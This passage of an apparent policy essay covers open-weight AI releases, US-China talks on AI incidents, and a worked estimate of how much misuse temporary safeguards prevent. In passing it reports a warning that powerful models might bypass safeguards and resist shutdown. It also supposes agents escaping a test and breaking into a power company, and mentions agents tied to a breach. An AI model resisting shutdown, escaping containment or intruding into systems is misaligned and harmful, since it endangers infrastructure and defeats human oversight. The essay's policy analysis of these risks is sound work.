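The Chinese government could make such restraint compulsory. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that the government can certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open releases have also benefited China by showing that it was not as far behind as many people thought and by getting businesses around the world to use its technology.

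Chinese officials may be growing more cautious. Actualno reports that in September a Chinese standards committee warned for the first time that the most powerful models might bypass their safeguards and resist being switched off. If Beijing came to see open weights as a danger to China, it would have reason to restrict them whatever the United States did.

The US and Chinese governments have started to discuss these dangers. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before President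 Trump's November visit to Shenzhen that the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents.

If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government. A prompt warning through an incident channel would help them stop the agents and make retaliation less likely. But a government can't warn another about an incident it doesn't know about, and OpenAI took a week to connect its own agents with the breach at Hugging Face.

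None of the aims Bessent listed would limit what either country trains or publishes. The two governments face much the same choice as the companies in the payoff table, but military power is at stake as well as money, and neither government can fine the other. Shared tests are a useful first step because a promise not to release dangerous models means little until both sides agree on how to recognise one. They would then need a way to check each other's results in case either suspected the other of cheating.

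### What a few months are worth

If open models always catch up, limits on closed models mainly gain time. Suppose a new model released without safeguards would lead to the same amount of misuse every month for 24 months. With safeguards, its developer stops 90 per cent of that misuse for four months. Then an equally capable open model appears, attackers switch to it at once, and the safeguards stop nothing more. In this example, the safeguards prevent 15 per cent of the misuse over the 24 months.

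Total misuse falls by 0.9 × 4/24, or 15 per cent. If defenders also use the four months to repair enough weaknesses to halve misuse from then on, the total falls further. There is then as much misuse in the first four months as in 0.4 months without safeguards, and as much in the other 20 as in 10 months without them. The total is 10.4 months' worth instead of 24, a fall of 57 per cent. The table also shows the result if the open model takes 12 months to arrive.

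| Time until an equal open model appears | Misuse prevented if defenders do nothing | Misuse prevented if they halve the later danger |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15% | 57% |
| 12 months | 45% | 70% |

When the gap is four months, how defenders use it matters more than how well the safeguards work. Safeguards that stopped 99 per cent of misuse instead of 90 would raise the 15 per cent only to 16.5. Each extra month before the open model arrived would add nearly 4 percentage points, and a two-week delay like the one Zhipu planned would add almost 2.

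The 57 per cent figure is generous because it is calculated as if all the repairs were due to the safeguards. Defenders might have made the same repairs in the same four months even if the developer had released the model without safeguards. Misuse would then have been 14 months' worth without safeguards and 10.4 with them, a fall of 26 per cent. The 57 per cent figure applies only if defenders would never have made the repairs without the safeguards, for example because they needed early access to the model or because attacks would have kept them too busy.

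Halving the danger in four months is also optimistic. If defenders reduced it by only a tenth, misuse would fall by 23 per cent instead of 57. A large software company might do much better, but many hospitals and water utilities would do worse. In biology, where screening rules and vaccines take far longer than software patches, the 15 per cent figure is probably more accurate. Safeguards against biological misuse therefore depend more on a long gap. This gives governments a stronger reason to seek agreement on withholding open models with dangerous biological skills than on withholding those that are merely good at finding software flaws.

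Other assumptions could make the estimates too low. Some criminals would take months to switch to an open model, or lack the chips to run it well. The calculation also covers only one model, but developers keep releasing new ones. If each new model stays protected for four months, attackers never have the newest one, and defenders with early access can stay ahead. That advantage lasts only as long as the leading companies keep their safeguards on every new model.

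A weaker open model does not undo the protection against loss of control that a company gets from containing a stronger model on its own servers. The risk returns when another developer builds an equally capable model without the same precautions, perhaps four months later. By then the first company may have learned how to contain such a model, but the second can benefit only if the first has shared what it learned. Anthropic has a good reason to keep secret how it speeds up its research, but that reason does not apply to its methods for controlling agents.
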